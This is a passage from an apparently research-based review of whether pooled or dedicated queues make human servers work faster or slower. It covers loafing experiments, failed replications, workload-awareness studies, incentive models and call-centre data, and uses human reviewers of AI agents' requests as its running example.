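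People also worked more slowly when they couldn't see how long the queue was. This effect depended on pay, unlike the effect of the queue's structure. When participants earned more for working fast, hiding the queue could slow them less or even make them faster. Parallel lines were still faster than single ones in nearly all the combinations, according to Scientific American's *The Science of Getting Through a Checkout Line Faster*.

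Shunko and colleagues name two causes, only the first of which is a form of loafing. The first is task interdependence, or how much a worker's results depend on what others do. Rosokha told Purdue University that people see a single line as a shared task, feel less accountable for it and may "expect others to pick up the pace". The second is how noticeable the feedback is, since workers who can see a line can watch their own work make it shorter.

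The experiment removes some of the doubts about the supermarket evidence, because no customer had to walk anywhere, participants had no neighbour to chat with, and no human colleague had to pick up what a slow participant left. If people still slowed down, a shared line may affect them even when their slowness doesn't burden anyone else, which would be closer to loafing than to free-riding.

### Two replications that found no difference

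The slowdown did not reappear when other researchers repeated the experiment. *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023) retested the main results of ten prominent papers, including the one that reported the slowdown. Long and Tong ran the online version again, and a second team at other universities repeated it a week later. Both teams used the original instructions and a flat fee, which they raised to $3 to meet current pay standards.

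| Experiment | People | Median, parallel lines | Median, single line | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunko and colleagues, online | 113 | 15.6 s | 18.0 s | 0.027 |
| First replication | 246 | 21.7 s | 21.9 s | 0.444 |
| Second replication | 252 | 24.6 s | 24.2 s | 0.430 |

The replications together had more than four times as many people as the original experiment but found almost no effect, and in the second one the single line was very slightly faster. This is strong evidence against the original finding, though less decisive than the sample sizes suggest, because people's times varied much more than in the original experiment and made the estimates less precise. Based on the standard errors that Long and Tong report, the combined results are compatible with anything from a single line that is about 2.5 seconds faster to one that is about 2.5 seconds slower. That range just includes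 the original difference of 2.4 seconds and a slowdown of 10%, roughly what Wang and Zhou measured.

The participants in the replications may also have paid less attention. About a fifth of them did not complete a single cart, and Long and Tong excluded those people because everyone in the original data had completed at least one.

Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2022), in *Reflection on the Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"*, stand by their result. They collected their data in 2013 and 2014, and they note that the pool of online workers may have changed since then. More of them may now use phones, on which the sliders are harder to move. They also argue that slower work changed the experiment. Customers arrived as often as before, so the lines must have been longer, and people behave differently under a heavy workload. They suggest that a shared line may slow people down when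 the workload is light but not when it is heavy.

The arithmetic supports the first part of this argument. The three simulated cashiers took 20 seconds per customer on average. With a participant who takes 16 to 18 seconds, the four cashiers have a load of roughly 85–88%. With one who takes 22 to 25 seconds, the load is 93–95%, and at that level a small increase in load makes lines much longer. But Shunko and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the replications didn't vary the workload to test it. If the explanation is right, it also narrows their finding considerably, because people would stop slowing down under heavy load, which is when pooling saves the most time and a slowdown would do the most damage.

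### Workers who expect to meet again

The researchers inferred effort from speed in both the supermarket and the simulated checkout. In *Cooperation in Queueing Systems*, Rosokha and Wei (2020) had people choose their effort explicitly in a game designed to tempt them to free-ride.

Two players serve one queue. Between two and four orders are waiting in each round. A player who chooses low effort processes one order, and a player who chooses high effort can process two if enough are available. Each player's pay depends on the number of orders that the pair processes together, but the cost of high effort falls only on the player who makes it. With four orders waiting, the points in the first of two experiments were as follows:

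| | Partner chooses high effort | Partner chooses low effort |
|---|---|---|
| You choose high effort | You 48, partner 48 | You 12, partner 50 |
| You choose low effort | You 50, partner 12 | You 25, partner 25 |

You earn more with low effort whatever your partner does. If you both reason this way, you each get 25 points instead of 48. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Players may work harder when they expect to keep the same partner, because the partner can respond to low effort with low effort in later rounds. Rosokha and Wei used a simulated die to decide after each round whether a pair would continue. The chance of continuing was one half, two thirds or five sixths, so pairs could expect two, three or six rounds together. The researchers also varied whether players knew how many orders were waiting when they chose their effort.

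The first experiment had 280 students and the second had 142. The second experiment presented the task more explicitly as serving a queue, changed the payoffs and gave players more games to learn from. The table shows how often players chose high effort in the second half of each experiment.

| Expected rounds together | First experiment, queue visible | First experiment, queue hidden | Second experiment, queue visible | Second experiment, queue hidden |
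|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9% | 8.9% | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 14.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 6 | 28.4% | 36.8% | 38.5% | 62.4% |

People worked harder when they expected to stay together longer. In the second experiment, with the queue hidden, the rate of high effort rose from 8% to 62%, although the work and pay stayed the same. If sharing a queue had simply made players less motivated, they would have had little reason to respond so strongly to the chance of another round.

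Seeing the queue helped when pairs expected to separate soon and did harm when they expected to stay together, although the harm was statistically significant only in the second experiment. In Rosokha and Wei's explanation, extra effort is wasted when only two orders are waiting, because two players can finish them at low effort. Players who can see the queue therefore relax when it is short and save their effort for longer queues. Players who can't see it have to decide how hard to work based on how many orders are likely to be waiting, which makes an agreement to work hard all the time easier to keep.

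Suppose both players work hard until their partner slacks once, then never work hard again. In the first experiment's game, this rule can sustain hard work only if the chance of another round is at least 72% when the queue is visible, or 58% when it is hidden.

Each cashier's bonus in the shop depended on their own transactions, whereas Rosokha and Wei paid people for the pair's output, which gives them a stronger reason to free-ride. They also did not test dedicated queues, so they measured what can restore effort in a shared queue, but not how much sharing lowers it. Their players could work out from each round's result what their partner had done. Rosokha and Wei assume that managers cannot see individual effort, so in their model colleagues, rather than managers, deter low effort. Retaliation would presumably be much harder to organize in a large team, where one person's low effort is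 hard to notice.

### When every job carries a name

Many shared queues record who did what. A call centre's system logs which worker took each call. In the example of five reviewers who answer AI agents' requests, the software could store the reviewer's name with each answer. If loafing requires anonymity, such records should be enough to prevent it.

If the supermarket slowdown that Wang and Zhou measured really was a lack of effort, anonymity cannot have been its main cause. The till records identified the cashier for every transaction, and cashiers' bonuses depended on how many transactions each of them completed, so they knew their individual output was being counted.

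The remaining condition is dispensability. When two cashiers share a line, each knows that the customer at the front will get served even if one of them dawdles, because the other can step in. That gives either cashier an opportunity to free-ride, and recording their names doesn't remove it.

However, a name in a record makes a worker identifiable in practice only if a supervisor looks at the record and can judge it. One slow transaction may just mean a full cart, and a low monthly count may mean a run of quiet shifts. Wang and Zhou had to adjust for the contents of each basket, the hour, the till and the form of payment before the slowdown showed clearly, and few supervisors would go to that trouble. The cashiers may have felt sure that nobody would notice a few seconds per customer, in which case both conditions were partly present.

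Records of completed jobs also don't show who left a job waiting, which matters more when workers decide for themselves when to take the next one. Suppose a request reaches the five reviewers at noon and sits in the shared line for twelve minutes, while two of them are free, before a reviewer called Ana answers it. The record shows Ana's name beside a late answer but not the colleague who saw the request at 12:01 and left it for somebody else. With dedicated queues, one reviewer would also have been responsible for the request while it waited.

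A worker's effort can become more or less dispensable from hour to hour, even when the queue's design stays the same. When every server is busy and the line is long, nobody else is free to make up for a slow worker, so each person's effort counts. Wang and Zhou note that some job design researchers expect less loafing under heavy workloads for this reason. Shunko and colleagues' account of the failed replications fits this idea, as does the behaviour of Rosokha and Wei's students. In the second experiment, among pairs who could see the queue and expected six rounds together, 7% chose high effort in the first round when two orders were waiting, 50% when there were three and 66% when there were four.

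Wang and Zhou also give an argument for the opposite. A cashier who finishes when the line is long is certain to get another customer at once, but a colleague may clear a short line first, so the reward for slowing down would be greatest when the line is longest. Their estimates lean towards the first view, because the gap between shared and dedicated lines narrowed by about two percentage points for each additional person waiting. But the margin of error was larger than the estimate itself, so the supermarket data cannot show whether a busy team loafs less than a quiet one.

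## Knowing one's own workload: a rival explanation

People who take full responsibility for their work and never slack may still work too slowly if they don't realize how much of it is waiting. *Workload awareness* is how accurately a server knows how much work is waiting for them. A server with a dedicated queue can count the line, but one with a shared queue has to estimate their share of the line, which depends on how fast everybody works.

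Suppose 15 requests are waiting for the five reviewers. If all five work at the same speed, each will answer about three. Ben, one of the reviewers, sees the line as the team's work and counts only the request on his screen as his own, so he works as slowly as he would if nothing were waiting. He isn't deliberately leaving requests to his colleagues, and he would gladly explain any of his answers to a manager. He would speed up if he knew that about three of the 15 were coming to him. If reviewers slow down because they don't realize how much of the queue will come to them, a manager could keep the pooled queue and show each reviewer their likely share.

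A mistake like Ben's could be large enough to matter. In the Shanghai supermarket, service was about a seventh shorter with two people waiting than with none. A cashier who had two people waiting but behaved as if there were none would take about 17% longer per customer, which is more than the whole gap Wang and Zhou found between shared and dedicated lines. This comparison is rough, because customers also use the wait to get ready to pay, which can shorten service too. *Load Effect on Service Times*, by Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, likewise allows for load to change service times through parts of the system other than the server.

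Reviewers who judge the length of the line correctly might slow down too, because pooling does shorten it. At 80% load, an average of 3.2 requests wait in each reviewer's dedicated queue, or 16 across the team. In a pooled queue, an average of only 2.2 wait for the whole team of five. Each reviewer still answers eight requests an hour, but anyone who judges their workload by the length of the line will think the job has become much lighter. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) reports that the most common finding in studies of workload is that people work faster when the system is busier, although they may tire and slow down again under very high loads.

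Song and colleagues could not separate the effect of having one's own patients from the effect of knowing one's workload, because the Californian emergency department gave physicians their own waiting patients and a screen listing them at the same time.

### Two experiments that measured both

Song, Armony and Roels (2024), in *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*, ran two online experiments, set in health care, to find out what part ownership and queue length awareness each play in the slowdown. They measured both, defining queue length awareness as how accurately servers can say how many customers they have. After a change in the type of queue, people worked faster with dedicated queues than with pooled ones, and the quality of their work was no lower. This result helps support the slowdown itself, since two teams had failed to reproduce the slowdown found in the simulated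 checkout.

To explain the difference in speed, Song and colleagues used the ideas of mediation and suppression. A *mediator* is a step between a cause and its effect. If dedicated queues make people more aware of their workload, and that awareness makes them work faster, then it mediates the queue's effect on speed. A *suppressor* is a step that works in the opposite direction and hides part of the effect.

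Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose dedicated queues save four seconds per customer. Better awareness saves three seconds, stronger ownership costs one, and something else saves two:

3 − 1 + 2 = 4

If researchers hold awareness constant in their analysis, the saving shrinks from four seconds to one, so the saving comes partly through awareness. If they hold ownership constant instead, the saving grows to five seconds, because ownership was offsetting part of it.

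In the experiments, people with dedicated queues were less likely to underestimate their workload, which partly explained why they worked faster. They also felt more ownership of the customers waiting, but this slowed them down and partly offset the gain in speed. Song and colleagues suggest that thinking about the customers in line may distract servers from the one they are serving.

According to the study's abstract, awareness accounts for part of the speed gain from dedicated queues, and ownership offsets part of it. Kagan reverses the ownership effect, describing the study as showing that dedicated queues improve speed because they make servers feel more ownership.

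The result is also surprising given the researchers' own earlier work. *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers* (Armony, Roels and Song, 2021) presented a mathematical model in which customer ownership is one reason pooling can disappoint. The physicians in California had also said that ownership motivated them.

Both findings could be right if the effect of ownership depends on the work. Emergency physicians have gaps while patients wait for tests, and they can use that time to free a bed for the next person on their list. Someone serving one customer at a time has no such gap, so any attention they give to the line takes time from the customer in front of them. A reviewer reading an AI agent's plan is probably more like the person serving customers, though a reviewer who has sent an agent back for more information has a gap to use.

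The evidence that awareness of workload made people faster is weaker than the evidence that dedicated queues did. The researchers varied the type of queue but only measured awareness and ownership. Knowing how many customers they have may make people work faster. But conscientious people may both keep count and work fast, and people who find the task easy may work fast and have attention to spare for the line. Statistical analysis can adjust for such differences only if researchers have measured them. Awareness was also only a partial mediator, so loafing or some other cause may explain part of the effect.

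When servers share a pooled queue, there is also no clear right answer to how large each server's own workload is, because a waiting customer belongs to no particular server until one takes them. A server who says that none of the people in line are theirs could be underestimating their workload or just reporting that they feel no ownership. These are different things, but a question about "your customers" can measure both.

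### After a switch to a shared line

Some participants in the experiments started with a dedicated queue and then moved to a pooled one. They kept their shorter service times and better awareness of the queue, but lost their stronger sense of ownership.

This fits the awareness explanation better than the ownership one, because people stayed fast and aware of their workload while their sense of ownership faded. But they may also have kept up their pace out of habit. If ownership had been distracting them, they should have sped up further when they lost it, unless the pooled queue slowed them by about as much in some other way.

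The finding matters for anyone who tests pooling on an experienced team. Reviewers used to dedicated queues might keep working at their old speed for a while after a manager pools the queues, so a short trial could miss a slowdown that appears later. New reviewers who start in the pooled queue would have no such habit. An online experiment cannot show whether the old speed lasts for weeks or months.

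### Workers with a queue of their own

Awareness of workload should be easier to study in people who don't share their work, because they can't leave it to anyone else. Kagan ran a series of pre-registered experiments with such workers, putting the hypotheses and planned sample sizes on record before collecting the data. Each condition had 100 to 111 online workers, each with their own queue.

The jobs were virtual grocery orders of one, three or ten items. Workers had to find the right products in a catalogue of 29 pictures without names. They earned $4 plus five cents per order, had no time limit, and had to complete every order before they could finish. In two of the four main rounds, workers had to redo any order with a mistake, so Kagan could compare speed at the same quality. In the other two, workers could make one mistake on a medium or large order and still be paid for that order,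 so Kagan could measure how careful they were.

In the first experiment, workers could see their whole queue, and a banner announced each new order. They completed an order about 4.7 seconds faster when the latest order had arrived within the past ten seconds than when it had arrived more than a minute earlier. This is a large difference, since the average order took about 20 seconds. The difference fell to 2.8 seconds when Kagan adjusted for the exact products in each order. Errors did not depend on how recently an order had arrived.

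Kagan then compared 107 workers who could see the queue with 100 who saw only their current order and got no announcements. Both groups had to take the orders as they came.

| | Queue visible | Queue hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 107 | 100 |
| Average time per order | 19.2 s | 20.8 s |
| Orders with an error | 11.1% | 10.4% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and Kagan concludes that hiding the queue leaves performance essentially unchanged, but the data are less clear than that. After adjustments, workers with a hidden queue took 1.26 seconds longer, with a standard error of 1.40, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 seconds faster to four seconds slower, or roughly 8% faster to 21% slower. That range includes a 10% slowdown, about the size of the one in the supermarket. The range for the error rate with a hidden queue is also wide, from about 7.5%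 to 16% of orders. Kagan also recruited the hidden-queue group in a separate wave, so the assignment of workers to a visible or hidden queue was not purely random.

Kagan explains the two results by saying that workers speed up when they see an order arrive and slow down in quieter stretches, so the two effects cancel out. But workers may instead have slowed down because they were tired or bored. New orders came every seven to ten seconds for the first 80 seconds of a round and then stopped, so anyone who had gone a minute without an arrival was at least 140 seconds into the round. Kagan adjusted for the length of the queue, which would remove some of the effect of tiredness or boredom but perhaps not all. If workers with a hidden queue slowed down just as much over a round, the sight of new orders would not be the reason.

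The order of jobs had a clearer effect on care. Kagan randomly assigned workers to choose their own order (an 11.4% error rate), take jobs as they arrived (11.1%), or do the easiest jobs first (7.9%). Imposing the easy-first order therefore cut errors by about 30%, while average speed hardly differed. Weaker workers benefited more, perhaps because they could practise on simple jobs before harder ones. The error rate fell by 5.2 percentage points at the tenth percentile of ability, compared with 2.7 points at the median.

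Workers who picked easy jobs of their own accord made more errors. In the first experiment, they made errors in 17.2% of the medium-sized orders they took ahead of an older, larger one, and in 9.0% of their other medium-sized orders. The gap largely disappeared when Kagan compared each worker only with themselves. Most of it therefore arose because careless workers tended to pick easy jobs, rather than because picking them caused errors.

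To reduce errors by workers like these, a manager would do better to change the order of the queue than to display its length. But Kagan points out that the most complex jobs would then wait longest. When the jobs are requests from AI agents, a late answer to the most complex ones may do the most damage.

### Whether seeing the queue matters only when others share it

In the simulated checkout, people worked more slowly when they could not see the queue, at least when they were paid a flat fee, whereas Kagan found no clear effect. This may be because the checkout had four cashiers, while Kagan's workers were on their own. A worker with their own queue knows that every job in it is theirs. They may not know how many jobs there are, but they can't make Ben's mistake of leaving out their share of a shared queue. They also can't use what they see to decide how much to leave to somebody else.

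Under this explanation, Kagan's result is compatible with the 2024 experiments. Those experiments kept visibility the same for everyone, as Kagan notes, yet awareness still differed between the two types of queue. So people can see a line and still misjudge how much of it will come to them. Making the line visible would then do little for a worker with a dedicated queue, and a team with a pooled queue might also need to see each person's share.

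The two papers' findings could also be consistent if seeing the queue has two opposite effects. A worker who sees ten waiting orders may hurry but also lose concentration. Kagan cites psychological research in which unfinished tasks stay on people's minds and interfere with what they are doing. This resembles the distraction that Song and colleagues suggest. Hiding the queue would remove both effects, so the average might barely change.

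But the experiments differ in so many other ways that the presence of colleagues may have nothing to do with it. People in the simulated checkout worked for a fixed ten minutes, so those paid a flat fee gained nothing by working faster. Kagan's workers had a fixed number of orders and could leave when they finished, which gave them a strong reason to hurry whether or not they could see the queue. A summary after each round also showed them how many orders they had completed, so even those who couldn't see the queue could probably guess how many to expect in the next round.

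Kagan's estimate is also too imprecise to show that a visible queue has no effect on people who work alone, though it is evidence against a large effect. It is plausible that visibility matters only when people share a queue, but this idea rests on a comparison between different tasks, and nobody in these experiments did the same task both alone and in a team.

### Separating ownership from awareness

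To find out which of the two explanations accounts for the slowdown, researchers would have to control both factors, not only the type of queue. For example, groups of five people could work through a common stream of jobs that a computer deals out in strict rotation. Everyone would get the same work however fast they worked, and only the information on their screens would differ.

Half the groups would see a name on every waiting job, and the other half would see no names. Within each half, some groups would also see a count, such as "three of these 15 jobs will come to you", and the rest would not. For the groups with names but no count, the screen would have to show only a few jobs at a time, since people could otherwise count their own. The possible explanations predict different results:

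| Explanation | Effect of a count without names | Effect of names without a count |
|---|---|---|
| People underestimate their workload | Faster | No change |
| People feel too little ownership | No change | Faster |
| Awareness helps, but ownership distracts | Faster | Slower |

A count might make people feel that the three jobs are theirs even without names. The researchers should therefore ask everyone how many jobs they think they have waiting and how responsible they feel for them, to check that each display changed only what it was supposed to. They should also use jobs with known right answers, as Kagan did, so that they don't mistake hasty work for efficient work.

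Under strict rotation, people can't leave work to others by going slowly. This helps separate the effect of ownership from the effect of knowing one's own workload, but it also removes a possible cause of the slowdown in real pools. Adding groups in which each job goes to whoever is free first would show how much people slow down when slower workers get fewer jobs.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If people's speed varied as much as in Kagan's comparison, researchers would need about 430 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown. Every participant's data can be used both to compare names with no names and to compare a count with no count, so about 860 people would be enough for both comparisons. If the five people in a group influence one another's speed, the experiment would need more groups.

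## Workers who choose their own speed: incentive models and call centres

When each job goes to whoever is free first, people can change how much work they get by changing how fast they work. A *strategic server* is a worker who chooses how fast or how thoroughly to work in response to incentives. Several mathematical models describe what strategic servers would do in pooled and dedicated queues. The models differ mainly in whether the servers want money, free time or good service for their customers. A model can show that slowing down makes sense for people with certain goals, but not that real workers have those goals or act on them.

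### What a faster worker gets

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, share a queue that receives 16 requests an hour. Each can finish ten an hour, so on average each gets eight. Ana then changes her speed while Ben keeps to his. Choi, Ching and Huang, in *Incentive Effects of Common and Separate Queues with Multiple Servers*, give a formula for the share of the requests that she gets:

(λa² + ab(a + b)) / (λ(a + b)² + 2ab(a + b − λ))

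Here a and b are Ana's and Ben's speeds in requests per hour, and λ is the total number of arrivals per hour, 16. The table compares the result with a dedicated queue, where Ana gets eight requests an hour whatever her speed.

| Ana's speed (per hour) | Requests she gets, shared queue | Minutes busy per hour, shared queue | Requests she gets, dedicated queue | Minutes busy per hour, dedicated queue |
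|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.6 | 50.8 | 8 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 48.0 | 8 | 48.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 43.1 | 8 | 40.0 |

If Ana works 20% faster in the shared queue, she gets about 8% more requests. When both reviewers are busy, the next request goes to whoever finishes first, which is more often the faster one. But a request that arrives when both are free is equally likely to go to either, however fast she works.

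A fee for each request, like the supermarket cashiers' bonus, would give Ana a reason to speed up. Suppose instead that she earns a flat salary and finds a fast pace tiring. By slowing to nine requests an hour, she leaves about three more for Ben to answer in an eight-hour shift.

But slowing down also makes Ana busier, because the extra time she spends on each request outweighs the time she saves by getting fewer requests. A salaried reviewer who wants an easier pace therefore has reason to slow down, while one who wants longer breaks has reason to speed up. Speeding up from ten requests an hour to 12 gives Ana eight more free minutes an hour with a dedicated queue, compared with about five in the shared queue.

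### Servers who earn a fee for each job

Gilbert and Weng (1998) modelled an agency that pays two independent operators a fixed fee per job. Each operator chooses how fast to work, and working faster costs the operator more. The agency wants to keep the average time in system below a limit as cheaply as possible, and can use either one common queue or two separate ones.

Gilbert and Weng's separate queues don't receive equal numbers of jobs regardless of speed. The agency divides the jobs so that the expected time in system is the same for both operators, which means the faster one gets more. Under this rule, Ana would get

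λ/2 + (a − b)/2

requests an hour. If she went from ten an hour to 12, she would get nine requests, compared with 8.6 from a common queue. So the separate queues reward speed more strongly.

Both operators settle on a speed at which neither can gain by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. At this speed, μ, a little more speed costs exactly as much as it earns:

c′(μ) = R/2 with separate queues

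c′(μ) = Rλ² / (2μ(2μ + λ)) with a common queue

R is the fee per job and c′(μ) is the marginal cost of speed, meaning the added cost of handling one more job per hour. The right-hand side of the second equation is smaller whenever the operators can keep up with the work, so they choose to work more slowly with a common queue.

Whether jobs then take longer overall depends on how much the operators slow down. Suppose the fee is just high enough that Ana and Ben would each choose ten requests an hour with separate queues, where the average time in system is 30 minutes. With a common queue, the equations give these results:

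| Cost of speed | Speed each chooses, common queue | Average time in system, common queue |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is fixed, as in the standard formulas | 10 per hour | 16.7 min |
| Rises with the square of speed | 8.7 per hour | 42 min |
| Rises with the fourth power of speed | 9.3 per hour | 25 min |

If working twice as fast takes four times as much effort, pooling makes the average time longer than 30 minutes. If it takes 16 times as much, the weaker incentive slows workers less, and pooling still shortens the average time. The outcome in the model depends on how steeply effort rises with speed, and nobody knows this for people reviewing requests.

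Choi and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of operators and find that they always choose a higher speed with separate queues. Competition also gets stronger as the group grows. For each extra job an hour that an operator can handle, the agency sends them half a job more if there are two operators and 0.8 of a job more if there are five. In the loafing experiments, by contrast, people tried less hard in larger groups, but they didn't earn a fee for their own output.

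Gilbert and Weng's result is a better argument for assigning more jobs to faster operators than for separating queues. If the agency split the jobs evenly regardless of speed, a faster operator would earn nothing extra, so neither operator would have any reason to work faster than necessary to keep up.

### Keeping the pool and still rewarding speed

A manager can combine a strong incentive with a pooled queue, as Cachon and Zhang (2007) show in *Obtaining Fast Service in a Queueing System Via Performance-Based Allocation of Demand*. They model a buyer that pays two suppliers a fixed fee per job. One of their examples is Sun Microsystems, which gave more business to memory-chip suppliers that scored better on delivery time and other measures.

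Cachon and Zhang's solution is a threshold rule. The manager makes one server primary and the other secondary. A new job goes to the primary server unless that server is busy and already has a set number of jobs waiting. The secondary server gets a job only when the primary has reached this limit and the secondary is free. The higher the manager sets the limit, the more work the primary server gets.

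The manager can reward a faster server by adjusting which server is primary and how high the limit is. If both are equally fast, the limit is zero and the rule works like an ordinary pool. The prospect of losing work keeps both servers fast, so the manager never has to take work away from either.

In the example where costs rise with the square of speed, the same fee could get Ana and Ben to handle almost 18 requests an hour each. The average time in system would fall to about four minutes. At that speed, their fees would only just cover the cost of their effort, so employees might well quit. The model also doesn't measure how well anybody does the work.

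The threshold rule also depends on the servers believing that the manager will stick to it. They may doubt this, because once a server has slowed down, the manager could get shorter waits by dividing the jobs differently. Cachon and Zhang also assume that the buyer knows each server's speed exactly, but a real manager would have to estimate it from a limited number of jobs.

Cachon and Zhang also found an error in Gilbert and Weng's proof. When the fee is high, operators with separate queues may compete so hard that they would lose money, and then no equilibrium exists. A higher fee therefore doesn't always lead to faster service, although the example with Ana and Ben avoids this problem.

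### Servers who want free time

In 2005 a large share of US call centres paid a fixed hourly wage with no bonus for performance, according to a survey cited by Gopalakrishnan, Doroudi and colleagues (2014), in *Routing and Staffing when Servers are Strategic*. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues model servers on such a wage, who like free time and dislike working fast. Each server chooses one speed and keeps to it, aiming to maximize

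(share of time free) − (cost of effort at that speed)

Working faster always brings more free time, but in a pooled queue some of it goes on requests that a colleague would otherwise have answered. When all servers start at the same speed, the equations imply that a small increase brings

1 − ρ + C/N

times as much free time in a pooled queue as in a dedicated one. As before, ρ is the load, N is the number of servers and C is the probability that a job has to wait. For five reviewers at 80% load, the result is 0.31. Extra effort that would earn a reviewer one free minute with a dedicated queue therefore earns about 19 seconds in the pool.

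Suppose effort rises with the square of speed, and each reviewer would choose to handle ten requests an hour with a dedicated queue. At 80% load, the five reviewers have no stable speed in a pooled queue. Whatever speed they share, each would be better off working slightly slower than the others, until the team can barely keep up with the requests. The model doesn't allow speeds lower than that, so in practice a manager would have to enforce a minimum.

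The effect is milder at 50% load. If each reviewer again chooses ten an hour with a dedicated queue, pooling lowers this to about 7.3 an hour. The average time in system is then 10.2 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for dedicated queues and 6.3 minutes for a pool where nobody slows down. Pooling still reduces the time, but the slowdown cancels about two-thirds of the gain. So when people want free time, pooling works best if they already have plenty of it, although there is also the least waiting to remove in that case.

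Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conclude that when workers choose their own speed, the margin of extra staff has to grow in proportion to the work. Suppose a large service has enough work to keep 400 people constantly busy. The usual rule adds a margin based on the square root of 400, perhaps 20 or 30 people. But if the burden of effort rises with the square of speed, the cheapest staffing that gives a stable speed leaves people free a quarter of the time, which means a total staff of about 533.

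The model also suggests rewarding fast workers with less work. Cachon and Zhang's suppliers want more jobs because each one pays a fee, but people on a fixed wage who value free time want fewer. Sending jobs to the fastest free server therefore punishes speed, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that no shared speed is stable under this rule. Always choosing the slowest free server has the same problem. A milder preference for slower servers gives a stable shared speed and shorter average times than choosing a free server at random. Before using the next job as an incentive, a manager needs to know whether the team sees it as a reward or a burden.

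### Servers who care about their customers

The servers in Armony and colleagues' model have no financial incentives. Because they feel ownership of their customers, it bothers them when service takes a long time or when those customers have to wait. Servers can care about one more than the other, and some think only about the customer they are serving, not the people in line.

Armony and colleagues find that this behaviour eliminates most of the benefit of pooling. For a given level of ownership, customers usually spend almost the same average time in the system with either type of queue. This is probably partly because pooling shortens the wait, so servers who care about waiting customers have less reason to hurry. They slow down and use up the time pooling would have saved.

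Dedicated queues can be much faster if servers both have so little ownership that they choose to be busy nearly all the time and care much more about how long service takes than about how long people wait. Such servers are similar to those who want free time, because a server who handles one customer at a time can reduce the total time spent serving only by being free more often. A pooled queue gives them only a weak reward for doing so.

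Armony and colleagues argue that the case for dedicated queues is stronger when switching to them also makes servers care about more of their customers, as seems to have happened in the Californian emergency department. But in later experiments by Song, Armony and Roels (2024), greater ownership of waiting customers slowed people down.

*When Several Queues Are Better Than One*, the researchers' article for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, limits the argument to work in which people have real discretion over their time, as Song did when discussing the emergency department. The article recommends assigning jobs in such knowledge-intensive work to particular people. The model alone doesn't support so strong a recommendation, because in most cases the model predicts almost no difference between the queues.

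People who review AI agents' plans also have this discretion, because they decide how much to check. If reviewers behave like the servers in this model, pooling their queues should change the average time in system only a little, whereas in the example with fixed speeds it fell from 30 minutes to 9.3.

### What call centres have measured

Call centres record how long each call lasts, and some agents appear to work strategically. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite data in which many calls lasted close to zero seconds because agents hung up on customers to get a rest. In a large pool, a customer who rings back will probably reach somebody else, so the agent escapes most of the consequences. A report of average call length would make the agent look fast. The data cover behaviour under only one system, so they don't show whether dedicated queues would have prevented the hang-ups.

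Call-centre agents can also stretch their work when there isn't much of it. *Work Expands to Fill the Time Available* (Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky, 2010) covers how to estimate a contact centre's capacity and decide its staffing when this happens. The title refers to Parkinson's law, the maxim that a task takes as long as people have for it.

When agents stretch their work to fill the time available, their past output is a poor guide to capacity. Suppose ten agents answer 500 emails on a busy day and 300 on a quiet one, and seem fully occupied on both. A manager who saw only the quiet day's records would conclude that 500 emails a day require about 17 agents. This can also distort comparisons of pooled and dedicated queues. If a company pools its queues just as demand falls, agents may slow down because they have less to do, and the slowdown will look like an effect of pooling.

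Splitting a large pool of agents into teams is a compromise between one common queue and a queue for every agent. *Analysis of the Impact of Team-Based Organizations in Call Center Management* (Jouini, Dallery and Nait-Abdallah, 2008) models a call centre that makes this change. Each team has its own customers, and only that team answers their calls. All agents have the same skills and all customers have the same needs, so the teams gain nothing from specialization. Managers can supervise small teams better, which makes agents faster and their answers better, but customers have fewer agents who can take their call.

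This disadvantage can be small. Suppose 50 agents each handle an average of eight six-minute calls an hour. Standard queueing formulas give average waits of about three seconds for a single pool, 1.2 minutes for five teams of ten, and 24 minutes if every agent has a separate queue. Even a modest improvement in speed could make up for a minute's wait. But the improvement is an assumption of the model, and the calculation shows only how large it would need to be.

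Linderman (1997), in *Performance Outcomes Related to the Implementation of Teaming in a Telecommunications Organization*, measured what happened when call-centre workers formed teams. In March 1996 a US telephone company randomly assigned the sales consultants at two of its offices to teams of seven to nine. The teams received training, met weekly and got more say in decisions such as overtime, but they did not get their own customers. Each call still went to whichever consultant in the whole district had been free the longest.

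Linderman compared the last three months of 1995 with the same months of 1996, using 40 consultants from the offices with teams and 67 from an office without them.

| Average per consultant | Teams, 1995 | Teams, 1996 | No teams, 1995 | No teams, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per call | 7.87 | 8.56 | 6.70 | 7.38 |
| Orders per 100 calls | 31 | 41 | 30 | 35 |
| Products sold per hour on the line | 3.41 | 4.86 | 3.34 | 4.42 |

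Calls got about 9% longer at the office with teams and 10% longer at the office without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Products sold per hour rose by 42% with teams and 32% without, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.0496). Revenue per order from the products that mattered most to the company fell slightly at both offices.

So the teams sold more in the same time, though they did not work through calls any faster. A study that measured only call length would have missed the increase in sales. Longer calls weren't necessarily a sign of slacking, since the company had found in an analysis that they tended to bring in more revenue and put less stress on consultants.

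However, the company didn't choose at random which offices would have teams, and the same manager ran both offices that had them, so some of the improvement may have been due to that manager. Sales also don't measure care, because a consultant can sell a customer something unsuitable.

Linderman's data on service quality are weaker. Supervisors listened to calls and scored consultants on 13 behaviours, including courtesy, job knowledge and correct paperwork. Among 29 consultants in teams, the average score rose from 85.7% in early 1996 to 92.9% at the end of the year. The other office had no matching individual scores, and the scoring system was new, so the consultants may have improved because they were getting this feedback for the first time.

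The sales figures suggest that teams might bring some of the benefits Jouini and colleagues assume, even when a whole district shares its calls. If so, a company that introduces teams and dedicated customers at the same time could easily credit the new queues with an improvement that the teams alone would have produced.

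## How large a slowdown cancels the gain from pooling

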